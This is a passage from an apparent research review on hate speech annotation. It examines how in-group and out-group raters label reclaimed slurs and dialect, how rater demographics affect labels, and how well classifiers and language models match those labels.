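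Raters could answer that a post did not target anyone, which measures recognition more directly. This answer fell from 15.0% of ratings without reflection to 9.3% with it, but the difference was not significant when the researchers treated each person as a single observation (p = 0.38).

The researchers describe the study as preliminary. They chose posts that were meant to divide readers, so the lack of a clear difference between people with and without relevant experience is more informative than it would be in a random collection of comments.

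### What raters' explanations show

Some of the explanations that Phutane and colleagues collected clearly show participants recognizing an insult that others might miss. One comment said that blind people can't have migraines triggered by light. A disabled participant explained that many legally blind people still have some vision. Someone who didn't know this might take the comment for a medical fact and miss that it accuses a blind person of lying about their symptoms.

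Other explanations are about severity. One participant, asked about a comment on how wheelchair users urinate, demanded to know how the questioner urinated. Anyone can see that the question is intrusive, so the participant's anger reflects how offensive it was more than any special knowledge. Disabled people also excused some remarks. One said that people who pray for someone's wheelchair to disappear may not realise that some people need one permanently.

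These explanations all came from disabled people. They show that disabled raters sometimes use knowledge an outsider could lack, but not how often outsiders lack it. Non-disabled people might have given the same explanation about partial sight, or understood the comment and considered it trivial.

*Activating the Annotator* includes explanations from raters with and without relevant experience. Two of the researchers coded 240 of these explanations, from 24 people. Among people who had not reflected beforehand, those with relevant experience mentioned their background in 36.7% of explanations, compared with 10.0% for the others. Each figure comes from only six people, but the gap is wide. Harm ratings differed little between people with and without relevant experience, so mentioning one's background evidently does not always lead to a higher rating. Some raters gave their own unfamiliarity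 with a phrase as a reason to consider it harmless.

Reflection raised the share of explanations based on the rater's own position from 20.8% to 50.8%. That category combines recognising a familiar kind of rhetoric with personal memories and statements of group membership. The first is a sign that the rater recognised the insult, but a painful memory could just as well make a remark that everyone understands seem worse. The form also asked people whether their identity had affected their reading, which probably encouraged such answers. The researchers coded explanations from twelve people in the reflection group, two of whom ended all ten of theirs with the same sentence about themselves.

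People may not know why they gave a rating. One immigrant relied on familiarity with political rhetoric throughout the task but later credited education, not immigration, for these interpretations. Both could have contributed, since people can learn the same coded language at university or from strangers who insult them with it.

The explanations are therefore evidence that in-group raters sometimes recognise insults that outsiders miss, but they do not show that this causes most of the difference between the two groups' ratings. A better method would be to ask raters what they think a post means before they score it. A rater who says that the post about demographic change criticises the government has missed the reference to the conspiracy theory, while one who describes the theory and still gives the post a 2 has understood the reference but disagrees about the harm.

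## Reclaimed slurs and speech within the group

Someone who knows how a group talks can recognize an insult in a polite remark, and can also tell when a remark containing a slur is not an insult. A gay man who greets a friend with a slur for gay men may mean it affectionately, and the friend will probably take it that way. The same word from a stranger in a passing car is an attack. A rater who sees only the text has to work out which of these uses it more closely resembles.

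### How one word can do both

Philosophers disagree about why a reclaimed slur is harmless when certain speakers use it. Popa-Wyatt's *Reclamation* reviews several explanations, three of which make different predictions about what a rater needs to know.

Claudia Bianchi argued in 2014 that in-group speakers who use a slur echo what bigots say while making it obvious that they reject it, much as someone soaked by rain might say "lovely weather" to mock the forecast. The echo can be a friendly joke or a deliberate political act.

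A straight woman joking with a close gay friend is a hard case for Bianchi's view. If he knows that she despises homophobia, he can tell that she is echoing the insult to reject it, so the word should be as harmless from her as from him. Popa-Wyatt notes that very close friends occasionally gain access to the reclaimed use in banter, but that friendly uses by outsiders often backfire. Bianchi's defenders can reply that people who overhear the joke don't know the woman's views, so they can't tell that she is rejecting the insult. Uses without irony are a bigger problem for the view, since someone who writes "queer" on a form that asks for their sexual orientation isn't mocking anybody.

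Other philosophers, including Robin Jeshion, think that the word gains a second meaning, as "mouse" did when people began using it for a computer device. This makes the answer on the form easy to explain, but it makes it harder to explain why the straight friend can't safely use the harmless meaning of the slur. She knows both meanings, and anyone who knows both meanings of "mouse" can use either. "Queer" causes less difficulty because many outsiders now use it neutrally. Jeshion allows for such differences by distinguishing pride reclamation, which turns a slur into an acceptable name for the group, from insular reclamation, in which members use it for camaraderie while it remains unacceptable as a name.

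A third view is that the speaker's identity determines whether they may use a slur. Popa-Wyatt argues that a slur puts its target in a subordinate role and the speaker in a dominant one, but that group members who apply the word to themselves perform a different act, which outsiders cannot. Luvell Anderson similarly ties the harmless use to "communities of practice", groups of people who share ways of talking. The straight friend needs permission, which a few friends may give her but strangers may not recognise.

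This view fits the outsider friend best. But membership in the group can't by itself make a slur harmless. Popa-Wyatt describes how less conspicuous gay men once used slurs for openly flamboyant ones, possibly with contempt.

The three views also lead to different advice for a rater who doesn't know who wrote a comment. If in-group speakers echo the insult, the rater should look for signs of mockery. If the word has two meanings, the rest of the sentence should usually show which one the writer intended. If permission to use the word depends on the writer's identity, the rater may never be able to judge the comment from its wording alone.

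Some members of a group reject reclamation altogether. Popa-Wyatt cites the philosopher Lynne Tirrell's distinction between "reclaimers", who want to take over a slur, and "absolutists", who think it will always convey contempt and should disappear. An absolutist may understand that a comment is affectionate and still rate it as harmful.

### Experiments on self-labelling

The psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues tested whether using a slur for oneself changes how people see the word. Their 2013 paper, *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels*, covers ten experiments. In the first, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur*, volunteers named a slur for their own social group. Half then recalled a time when the group had power, and half a time when it was powerless. Those who recalled power said they were more willing to use the slur for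 themselves. In a similar experiment, the effect came from the group's power rather than the individual's.

In other experiments, people felt more powerful after labelling themselves with a slur, observers saw both them and their group as more powerful, and the slur seemed less negative. Popa-Wyatt reports that these effects did not appear with ordinary descriptive words such as "woman", names for a majority such as "straight", or labels expressing contempt that people consider deserved, such as "Nazi".

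The experiments show that an observer's opinion of a slur can shift when a member of the group claims it. They provide weaker evidence of how reclamation happens in a community. For example, white volunteers could take part by naming a slur for white people, but Popa-Wyatt points out that nobody has tried to reclaim slurs for powerful groups. Being willing to use a word in a laboratory also differs greatly from adopting it among friends.

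In later work, Cynthia Wang, Gloria Cheng and Jennifer Whitson compared people who claimed a slur ("I am X") with people who rejected it ("I am not X"). According to Kellogg Insight's *To Reclaim a Slur or Reject It*, claiming the slur did more to weaken it, but observers considered people who claimed it less likable and less suitable for a job or promotion.

Even "queer" has not become fully neutral. In *The Use and Perception of Reclaimed Group Labels for Lesbian Women and Gay Men* (Klysing, Braun and colleagues, 2024), 276 people read about someone who described themselves with an ordinary word ("lesbian" or "gay"), with "queer", or with a slur. Participants found the ordinary words less offensive than "queer" or the slur. A rater who scores a comment higher because it contains "queer" may therefore be reacting to the word as many other people would.

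### Gender-queer raters and QueerReclaimLex

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) studied how much an author's identity matters to raters. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, they asked transgender and non-binary people to judge the same text twice, once assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur insults and once assuming that the author did not.

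The researchers built QueerReclaimLex from tweets by people whose profiles listed non-binary pronouns. They looked for tweets that used a slur in a possibly harmless way but that the classifier Detoxify scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slur with a blank, which gave them 109 templates, and filled each blank with eight different slurs in turn, initially producing up to 872 texts. Two of six raters, recruited through the organisation Queer in AI, labelled each text as harmful, not harmful or uncertain.

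Dorn and colleagues' raters labelled 15.5% of the texts harmful when the author was a member of the group and 82.4% when the author was an outsider. The instructions created much of this gap, because nine of the eleven criteria for harm applied only to outsiders. For example, using a slur with contempt counted as harmful only if the author was an outsider. Raters who followed the instructions had to treat the two kinds of author differently, whatever they personally thought.

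Some texts also make little sense if an outsider wrote them. One template refers to a group by a slur and adds that "some of us are actually really dumb". In 464 cases, both raters agreed that the text implied an in-group author. To imagine an outsider writing one of these texts, a rater may have had to imagine someone pretending to belong to the group, which could look worse than an outsider using the slur without that pretense.

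How the slur was used still mattered. Raters were more likely to label an in-group author's use of the slur harmful when the author applied it to someone else or to a group of people. They were less likely to label an outsider's use harmful when the outsider quoted the slur, recalled someone using it, discussed it, or objected to someone else's use of it. However, raters were often uncertain about these cases. The pattern fits the idea of an echo, since people who quote a slur to object to it are clearly distancing themselves from it.

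The two raters gave the same answer on 83% of texts with an in-group author and 69.5% of texts with an out-group author. The corresponding Cohen's kappas were 0.80 and 0.60, which look too high. With three possible answers, unweighted kappa could hardly exceed 0.75 at 83% agreement, so the researchers may have used a weighted version that counts near misses as partial agreement. They also removed 88 cases in which one rater answered "harmful" and the other "not harmful", so the later results leave out the sharpest disagreements.

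Some raters also judged slurs for groups they didn't belong to. Of the four who gave personal details, all identified with "queer", two with each of the slurs for gay men and lesbians, and only one with a slur for transgender people. A non-binary rater who judged a slur for lesbians may have been guessing how lesbians would react.

### How far the models were from the raters

Dorn and colleagues compared these labels with the output of two toxicity classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify, and three language models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. The language models received the same definition of harm as the raters. When the author was in-group, GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the texts that raters considered harmful, but raters considered only 18% of the texts it flagged to be harmful. If 15.5% of the 752 texts in this comparison were harmful, GPT-3.5 flagged about 630, including roughly 80% of the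 harmless ones.

Telling the language models that the author was an in-group member helped little. Worked examples with explanations helped GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 more. The best F1 score was 0.53 for Llama 2. F1 combines the share of harmful texts found with the share of flags that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. The choice of slur to fill the blank also strongly affected the models' judgments but made almost no difference to the raters'.

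The models still flagged far too many harmless texts that clearly implied an in-group author, but they may have responded to some of the clues to authorship. By a rough calculation, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless texts in this set, compared with 80% overall. The researchers report that the models did even worse on this set, with F1 scores of 0.24 or less, but that conclusion is doubtful. The published figures suggest that only about 15 of the 464 texts were harmful, and F1 tends to fall when harmful texts are rare, even if a model makes no more mistakes on harmless ones.

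All three language models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison is still useful because it shows that whether a label looks right can depend on an unstated assumption about the author.

### How members of one community disagree

Dorn and colleagues gave raters rules, whereas the April 2026 study *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* asked raters for personal opinions based on their lived experience. Its researchers recruited people through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people who work in artificial intelligence. Raters chose among the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word, and had to belong to a community that has reclaimed the slur they judged. The researchers provided no training, believing that people from these networks already understood why careful labelling matters.

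For each slur, the researchers selected 100 texts from about 12,000 posts on X and from existing datasets. They used Detoxify's identity attack scores to include both high- and low-scoring texts. Raters answered whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was aimed at, the context in which it appeared and what kind of reclamation it showed, if any. They then said whether they would want an automatic moderation system to report the text as hate speech if the author was in-group, and whether they would if the author was an outsider.

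The percentages below come from the published counts, leaving out blank answers. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha (0 means no better than chance).

| | F-word | N-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raters** | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| **Would report, in-group author** | 29% | 24% | 41% |
| **Would report, outsider** | 56% | 54% | 56% |
| **Agreement: is it derogatory?** | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| **Agreement: kind of reclamation** | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
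| **Agreement: report, in-group author** | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| **Agreement: report, outsider** | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |

(One passage gives nine raters for the f-word and six for the b-word, but the number of answers matches the figures in the table.)

For all three words, raters were less inclined to report an in-group author. They also often disagreed about which texts to report. Two randomly chosen raters would disagree on about 30% of the texts containing the n-word if the author was Black and about 53% if the author was not, slightly more than the 50% expected if they had decided by tossing coins.

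This is surprising, because both people the researchers interviewed about the n-word said only in-group members should use it. But someone can believe an outsider shouldn't say a word without wanting software to report every instance as hate speech. If some raters wanted nearly all outsiders' uses reported and others wanted hardly any, agreement would be close to zero even though each rater applied a consistent rule. The overall agreement figures cannot show whether this happened.

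### Why they disagree

Some raters interpreted the same text differently. One tweet used the b-word for women and said they "want a lemonade moment so bad". One rater took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense, and they gave its context opposite labels. Other posts used the b-word for a dog or the f-word for cigarettes. Such texts add disagreement that has little to do with attitudes to reclamation.

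The study also includes interviews with seven raters, who gave reasons for their judgments that more context would not change. One transgender person did not reclaim the f-word, despite being LGBTQ, because they thought of it as belonging mainly to gay men who are not transgender. Another interviewee compared the f-word with slurs in their first language, which reflect differences of class and caste, and found the English word more "chic".

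People who discussed the b-word said that men in some countries use it to keep women in their place, while in the United States women and queer people also use it lightly. They thought younger people were more likely than older people to use it in a reclaimed way. People who rated uses of the n-word had changed their own boundaries around it as they moved between communities and learned more of its history. One thought the "-a" spelling was more likely to be friendly than the "-er" spelling.

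There were few raters. They knew about AI research, came from several countries and did not all speak English as a first language, so the study can't show how much Black Americans or American women in general disagree. It also had no outsiders for comparison, and they might have disagreed just as much, particularly about short texts without surrounding conversation.

Still, the low agreement is a reason not to treat the higher agreement in QueerReclaimLex as evidence of a shared community view. Clear rules and the removal of texts the raters disagreed on would raise agreement even among people with very different opinions.

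### Different rules for different slurs

*IYKYK* also examines when a rater's decision changed with the identity of the author. For the f-word, such a change was 42 percentage points more likely when the rater saw the slur as an expression of pride than when the rater saw no reclamation. For the n-word, it was 56 points more likely when the text quoted the slur than when it discussed the group's identity. For the b-word, the author's identity mattered slightly less in quotations. (The paper calls these results not statistically significant, although its table marks many of them as significant. With six to nine raters per word, they are best treated as clues.)

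The result for the n-word is hard to explain with the idea of an echo. Quoting a word is one of the clearest ways to distance oneself from it, so an outsider's quotation should be fairly acceptable. If permission depends on identity, we wouldn't expect quotation to help, because the outsider has still used a word that belongs to others. In QueerReclaimLex, however, quotation did make outsiders' use of LGBTQ slurs more acceptable, so an explanation that works for one slur may not work for another.

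How closely Perspective's scores matched raters' judgments also depended on the word. The researchers compared its identity attack scores with the share of raters who would report each text. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not, so the scores were roughly what raters would give if every author were an outsider. Every text containing the n-word scored at least 0.40. The average difference for the f-word was 0.31 for authors in the targeted group and 0.30 for others, and for the b-word it was 0.18 and 0.22.

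The researchers conclude that Perspective generally better matches the assumption that the author is an outsider, but this result comes entirely from the n-word. For the other two words, the average differences are about 0.25 for in-group authors and 0.26 for outsiders.

### Guessing who the author is

Raters of real comments rarely know who wrote them, so they have to guess, and the guess can change the label. Suppose two raters both follow the average pattern for the n-word, reporting 24% of texts by Black authors and 54% of texts by others. A rater who assumes that 80% of the authors are Black will report about 30% of the texts, while one who assumes that 20% are Black will report about 48%, even though both apply the same standard.

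In-group raters may be better at this guess because they know how the group talks, but the text doesn't always contain enough information. For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected examples of more than 500 queer slang terms from Reddit, podcasts, and film and television subtitles. The first author and three colleagues initially labelled whether a term had its queer meaning, whether the sentence was harmful, and whether its author was in-group. Then 33 volunteers with a range of gender identities and sexualities each checked 20 examples.

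Volunteers agreed well with the first author about what a sentence meant (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) and moderately about harm (0.66). Agreement about the identity of the sentence's writer was low (0.22), though some of this disagreement may be about how certain the identity was, because the five possible answers included "implied" and "unclear".

The four researchers also found identity the hardest question in a trial round, where they agreed 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 75% after they discussed their differences and improved the guidelines, so a lack of preparation might explain some of the low agreement among volunteers. But people who discuss their answers can also learn to make the same guess without becoming more accurate, and the researchers had no record of who had actually written the texts.

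One remedy is to give more information about the author. In the 2026 MultiPRIDE shared task, a competition in which teams build systems for the same data, systems had to decide whether LGBTQ-related terms in tweets were reclaimed. In one version of the task, they also received the author's profile description. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) reports that the data for that version included 1,086 Italian tweets, 19% with reclaimed terms, and 876 Spanish tweets, 15% with reclaimed terms.

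Tedeschini and Fasulo built one of the competing systems. They first had a language model predict from each tweet and profile whether the author seemed to belong to or support the LGBTQ community, then trained a second model on those predictions and combined it with a hate speech model. On the official test, their macro F1 scores, which weight reclaimed and other uses equally, were 0.85 for Italian and 0.70 for Spanish. A system that labeled every tweet "not reclaimed" would have scored about 0.45 if the test set had a similar mix of tweets.

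In the researchers' own trials, adding a model of the author's identity did not improve on a simpler system. Average scores were 0.88 with it and 0.90 without it for Italian, and 0.64 and 0.67 for Spanish. Neither difference was statistically significant. The simpler system also used the authors' profiles, so this doesn't show that knowing the author is useless. The language model judged about 40% of the authors to be affiliated with the LGBTQ community, but under a fifth of the tweets were reclaimed uses, which shows how loosely identity and reclamation are connected.

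*IYKYK* opposes systems that predict who belongs to a marginalised group, because such predictions can be used for surveillance. Someone who has not come out to their family has good reason to agree, even if the prediction would save a few harmless posts from deletion.

### Are in-group raters more lenient than outsiders?

In *IYKYK*, in-group raters were 16 to 30 percentage points less likely to want a text reported if the author was also in-group. This is fair evidence that they tolerate slurs more from members of the group than from outsiders. The gap may be exaggerated, because the same person answered for both authors one after the other, which encourages people to think about whether the author should matter.

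It is much less certain that in-group raters are more lenient than out-group raters. Neither Dorn and colleagues' study nor *IYKYK* included out-group raters for comparison, and outsiders who know that the author is gay might be just as lenient. In psychological research on self-labelling, sexual-minority participants have taken less offence than heterosexual participants when a gay man used a derogatory label for himself. This suggests in-group leniency, but only towards self-labelling by someone whose identity all the participants knew.

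Nor does reclamation readily explain the amplified harm in ModelCitizens, since language models wrote those posts.

### African American English

Dialect raises a similar problem even when no slur is used. African American English has its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary, and outsiders may mistake its ordinary expressions for rudeness. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that tweets with features of this dialect were more likely to be labelled toxic in widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets labelled tweets in African American English, and tweets by people who identified themselves as African American, as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets.

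Sap and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether the link between dialect and labels arose only because the tweets in African American English contained more real insults. They kept the tweets the same but told some raters that a tweet was probably in African American English, and encouraged others to consider the author's likely race. These raters were significantly less likely to call the tweets offensive than raters who saw the tweets without comment.

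Some of the original labels therefore came from reading the tweets without their social context. But the more lenient labels weren't necessarily right. A white rater may excuse a real insult for fear of seeming racist, and the dialect hint was only a program's estimate. The experiment also changed only what raters were told, so it can't show whether Black raters would have been more lenient without the hint.

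Two years later, *Annotators with Attitudes*, by Sap and colleagues, found that raters' beliefs mattered too. Conservative raters and those with more racist beliefs were more likely than others to rate African American English as toxic, but less likely to rate anti-Black posts that way. General strictness can't explain both results. If many such people label a dataset, a classifier trained on it could learn to penalise Black people's ordinary speech and overlook attacks on them.

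More recent evidence suggests that classifiers still mistake harmless queer slang for toxic speech. Veloso and colleagues judged 3,405 examples of queer slang to be harmless, then tested two toxicity classifiers on them. One wrongly flagged 7.8% and the other 31.2%. Reclaimed slurs received the highest toxicity scores, but some expressions without slurs scored about as high, including "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly). Many of these expressions came from drag performers in African American and Latino communities. Language models were also worse at predicting text that contained slang from those communities than text with other queer slang.

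Dataset makers can handle dialect more easily than reclaimed slurs. The features of a dialect are in the text, so dataset makers can explain an unfamiliar expression to a rater without claiming to know who wrote it. A two-word post consisting of a greeting and a slur may contain nothing to explain, and its label will depend on who the rater imagines wrote it.

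## Disagreement within a group and its effect on the combined label

In *IYKYK*, in-group raters agreed no better than chance on which texts containing the n-word to report when the author was an outsider. If members of a group disagree this much, a rater's membership does little to predict their label. Membership can still affect a comment's final label, because dataset makers combine several ratings into one. Combining them can magnify a small average difference between groups or erase a large one.

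### How much of a rating membership explains

Ratings vary because comments differ, raters differ and each rater can be inconsistent. Researchers can estimate how much of this variation is associated with rater traits such as age, gender and race. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) puts that share below 10% for many language tasks. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, race accounted for only about 1% of the variation in offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts.

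Low shares are unsurprising because the comments usually differ far more than the people who rate them. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) describes a regression on sexism labels with a separate baseline for each tweet and each rater. The tweets' baselines had a variance of 33.72 on the log-odds scale, so a tweet one standard deviation above average had about 330 times the average tweet's odds of being labeled sexist. The figure is probably so large because raters were unanimous about many tweets. The rater's gender had no significant effect.

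Disagreement that makes up a small share of the total variation in labels can still matter for contested comments. If a dataset contains many remarks about the weather and many death threats, the difference between the labels for those two groups will be much larger than any disagreement about the comments in between.

### A real difference that doesn't help to predict anyone

Suppose 1,000 deaf and 1,000 hearing raters judge the remark that nobody should leave a child alone with a deaf person. Of the deaf raters, 65% label it hateful, compared with 55% of the hearing raters. With this many raters, a ten-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

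If you know nothing about one of these 2,000 people, the best guess for the label they gave is "hateful", which is right 60% of the time. That is still the best guess if you learn whether the person is deaf, so your accuracy stays at 60%. Group membership explains about 1% of the variation in these labels.

Even if most deaf raters found a remark hateful, a particular deaf rater may not have. Assuming that they did is an example of what statisticians call the ecological fallacy, which is treating a fact about a group as a fact about each member. The person's own ratings of similar remarks would be a better guide. Someone who has called nine out of ten of them hateful will probably do so again.

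A difference between groups that explains only 1% of the variation in individual labels can decide the combined label. If 55% of deaf raters and 45% of hearing raters considered a remark hateful, group membership would explain 1% of the variation in a pool with equal numbers of each. Knowing a rater's group would raise the share of labels guessed correctly only from 50% to 55%. Yet a majority vote of 1,001 raters would almost certainly label the remark hateful if the raters were deaf and not hateful if they were hearing. With panels of five, the chance of a "hateful" label would be 59% for deaf raters and 41% for hearing raters.

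### Does membership help once the rater is known?

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* tests whether a program trained on a person's ratings predicts their other ratings better when it is also given their group. The researchers used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from the survey by Kumar and colleagues. In the basic version, one language model processed every comment, and a separate final layer for each rater turned its output into that person's predicted rating. The researchers then added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexuality.

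The shared layers brought no significant improvement. Each person had contributed about 22 ratings, so the program may already have learned from those ratings anything that group membership would have added. The researchers also expected group membership to be more useful when the comments are about those groups, but they could not test this with the survey.

In a larger experiment, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, also looked at raters the program had never seen. They combined 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States on five tasks, which included the offensive Reddit comments from POPQUORN and one of the sets of chatbot conversations. The others concerned intimacy, politeness and sentiment. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each person's exact answer from one of four inputs:

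- the text alone
- the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education
- the text and a number identifying the rater
- the text, the number and the personal details

When the same raters appeared in training and testing, the personal details improved the predictions, but the identifying number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. When the test raters were new, neither the details nor the number helped meaningfully. The number could not have helped, because the new raters' numbers were not in the training data. But if the program had learned how older women tend to rate, for example, the details should have improved its predictions for a new rater who was an older woman.

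Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the program had used the details to identify individual raters. If a dataset contains only one Latina in her early forties with a college degree, those details identify her. They therefore compared raters whose combination of details was unique with raters whose combination was common. The predictions improved most for raters with unique combinations and did not improve consistently for the others.

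This is good evidence against using demographic details instead of asking people, at least for ordinary text. It is weaker evidence against an own-group effect, because none of the five tasks matched raters to the groups under discussion and the program had to predict exact answers. A real difference in averages may not change the best guess about any one person's answer, as the deaf and hearing raters illustrate.

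### A study that reached the opposite conclusion

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, from April 2026, reports that demographic details help a great deal if a program uses many of them together. Using part of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and part of the Kumar survey, the researchers trained a program to place raters on a map, closer together if they gave the same text the same label and further apart if they didn't. The program then combined a rater's position with the text to predict the label. On hate speech, it had an F1 score of 0.725, compared with 0.415 for a program that used only the text. On toxicity, the scores were 0.645 and 0.486.

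The new method's gain on hate speech largely disappears when the text is converted into numbers in a different way. The main results use a tool called Sentence-BERT. With BERT and RoBERTa instead, the text-only program scored 0.698 and 0.702 on hate speech, and the new method scored 0.708 and 0.710. These gains of about one point are smaller than the typical variation between training runs, so the large gap in the main results seems to come mostly from the text-only program's unusually weak performance with Sentence-BERT. For toxicity, a gain of three to four points remained.

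Even that gain does not show that groups have distinctive views. The training and test texts were separate, but about two-thirds of the raters in the toxicity test, and nearly all of those in the hate speech test, had also appeared in the training data. Many raters probably had a unique combination of education, politics, age, gender, race, sexuality and other details, so the program could have recognised individuals. Separate scores for raters who appeared only in the test would help to show whether it did. The other programs also had an advantage in predicting individual ratings because they were trained on them, while the text-only program was trained on majority labels.

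The researchers also found that, in the hate speech data, a rater's neighbours on the map shared their education 2.6 times as often as chance would predict, but their race only 1.2 times and their sexuality 1.16 times as often. These ratios aren't comparable, so they don't show that race and sexuality matter least. Most raters are straight, so two random raters have the same sexuality 78% of the time, and the ratio for sexuality could never exceed 1.29. The program also calculates each position from the rater's personal details, so people with similar details should end up near one another even if they label comments differently.

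### Disagreement that fits no grouping

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that race and gender accounted for some of the polarisation in four datasets. They also looked for disagreement that no grouping could account for. Suppose five raters score a comment 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5. Any three of them will include two people whose scores are at least two points apart, with nobody in between. No group of three or more will therefore agree, whether the raters are divided by gender, politics or any other trait.

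They found comments like this in the data from Kumar and colleagues and from Sap and colleagues, where most comments have five or six ratings. They suggest that such a small panel may not include a group that would explain the split. They found none in the chatbot data, which have about 70 or more raters per conversation, partly because three people who agree are easy to find among 70 and partly because those conversations were less divisive to begin with.

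Their measure also doesn't show whether the groups it singles out are united or divided. According to its formula, a group's score is positive when its members' ratings are more polarised than those of random groups. But Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos interpret a positive score as a sign that the group disagrees with other raters, and a negative one as a sign that its members disagree among themselves. African American raters in the Kumar survey had a score of 0.21. The formula implies that they were unusually divided, but the written interpretation implies that they disagreed with other raters. The difference matters to dataset makers because a few members can speak for a group only if it is united.

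The researchers estimate that about 20 raters per comment are enough to measure a group's polarisation reasonably well, since further raters add little. Only the chatbot datasets had enough raters to test this, so the number may differ for hate speech.

### Five raters, one label

Most datasets have far fewer than 20 ratings per comment. Suppose a group makes up 13% of the pool, about the share of Black participants in the first study by Sap and colleagues, and five raters are drawn at random for each comment. The chance that exactly k of them belong to the group is the number of ways to choose k people out of five, multiplied by 0.13 for each member and 0.87 for each outsider:

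| Group members among the five | Calculation | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.87⁵ | 49.8% |
| **One** | 5 × 0.13 × 0.87⁴ | 37.2% |
| **Two** | 10 × 0.13² × 0.87³ | 11.1% |
| **Three or more** | 10 × 0.13³ × 0.87² + 5 × 0.13⁴ × 0.87 + 0.13⁵ | 1.8% |

The group has a majority on fewer than one comment in fifty, and on half of the comments it has no say at all.

A targeted group can still influence a label when its members are a minority of the raters, because one member can break a tie between the other four. Suppose 80% of the group and 40% of outsiders would call a comment hateful. A majority of five outsiders would label it hateful 32% of the time. This rises to 41% for five raters from a pool that includes the group in proportion to its size, and to 94% for five members of the group. Proportional inclusion therefore moves the label slightly towards the group's view.

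Adding more raters from the same pool makes this worse for the group. Because only 45% of the whole pool would call this comment hateful, a larger panel is less likely to contain, by chance, a majority who would. With 101 raters, the chance of a "hateful" label falls from 41% to about 17%.

A dataset maker can avoid this by choosing in-group raters for each comment, as Suvarna and colleagues did for ModelCitizens. But a few members may then misrepresent a divided group. If 80% of the group consider a comment hateful, most of a random three will judge it not hateful about 10% of the time. If only 60% consider it hateful, this rises to about 35%. In ModelCitizens, where three in-group raters judged each post, overall agreement was moderate at best, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ people to 0.47 for posts about women. These figures apparently cover all six raters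 of each post, so they do not show how much the in-group raters agreed with each other.

A 60% majority within the group is a weak basis for calling a comment hateful on the group's behalf. The majority-vote label, whether hateful or not, doesn't show that 40% disagreed.

### Predicting each rater before combining

Some researchers keep the individual ratings and train a program to predict each one, so that someone can decide later whose views should count. In jury learning, which Gordon, Lam and colleagues introduced in 2022, the program receives the text, a code identifying the rater and the rater's personal details. According to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, users then choose the make-up of a jury. The moderator of a forum for deaf people might ask for eight deaf and four hearing jurors. The system picks suitable raters from the dataset, predicts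 how each would label a new comment and combines the predictions.

This method can give a group that makes up 13% of the pool two-thirds of the votes, but it can't add views that nobody recorded. A jury based on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus would draw its Muslim members from the same 56 people every time, each of whom had judged about 17 posts. The program might predict those 56 people's labels well and still misjudge how Muslims in general would label posts.

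Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) also predicted individual ratings in *When the Majority is Wrong*. A program like theirs can estimate a target group's view by averaging the predictions for raters who belong to it. Orlikowski and colleagues note that demographic details improved Fleisig's predictions, while codes identifying each rater made them worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski's team found the reverse, and they suggest that the dataset or the program's design might explain the difference. For instance, an identifying code helps little if a person has rated only a few comments.

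The results from Gordon and colleagues do not resolve the conflict. Their full jury-learning program did much better than a version with personal details but no identifying codes. They did not test a version with identifying codes but no personal details, so it is unclear whether the details added anything.

### What classifiers learn from each group's labels

A classifier trained on one group's labels should reproduce some of that group's judgments. Suvarna and colleagues tested this by training three versions of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. One was trained on the in-group labels in ModelCitizens, one on the out-group labels and one on a majority vote of both. They then compared each version's answers with the in-group labels for 669 other posts.

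| Labels used for training | Accuracy on in-group labels | Posts correct, out of 669 |
|---|---|---|
| **In-group** | 75.2% | 503 |
| **Combined** | 74.9% | 501 |
| **Out-group** | 72.3% | 484 |
| **None (the original model)** | 64.3% | 430 |

(The last column is calculated from the percentages.)

The test favours the version trained on in-group labels, because in-group labels were also used to score it. Even so, it got only about two more posts right than the version trained on combined labels, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It got about 19 more right than the version trained on out-group labels. That difference would be statistically significant only if there were fewer than about 95 posts that exactly one of the two versions got right, and the published results do not give that number.

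Most of the improvement came from training on people's labels, regardless of which group provided them. The out-group labels raised accuracy by 8 points over the original model, and the in-group labels raised it by 10.9. The groups agreed on most posts, so training on either set of labels changed the model in much the same way.

The classifier trained on in-group labels was still far from reproducing them. In the whole dataset, the two groups gave the same label to 72.5% of posts. If that also holds for the test posts, copying the outsiders' labels would give 72.5% accuracy, less than three percentage points below the trained classifier.

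Existing moderation tools did worse, with Perspective matching the in-group labels 58.6% of the time and OpenAI's moderation service 63.6%. About 40% of the posts in ModelCitizens are toxic, so a program that labeled every post harmless would have been right about 60% of the time. Some of the gap may arise because these tools apply a general standard of toxicity, while the in-group raters judged whether a post would be toxic to one particular group.

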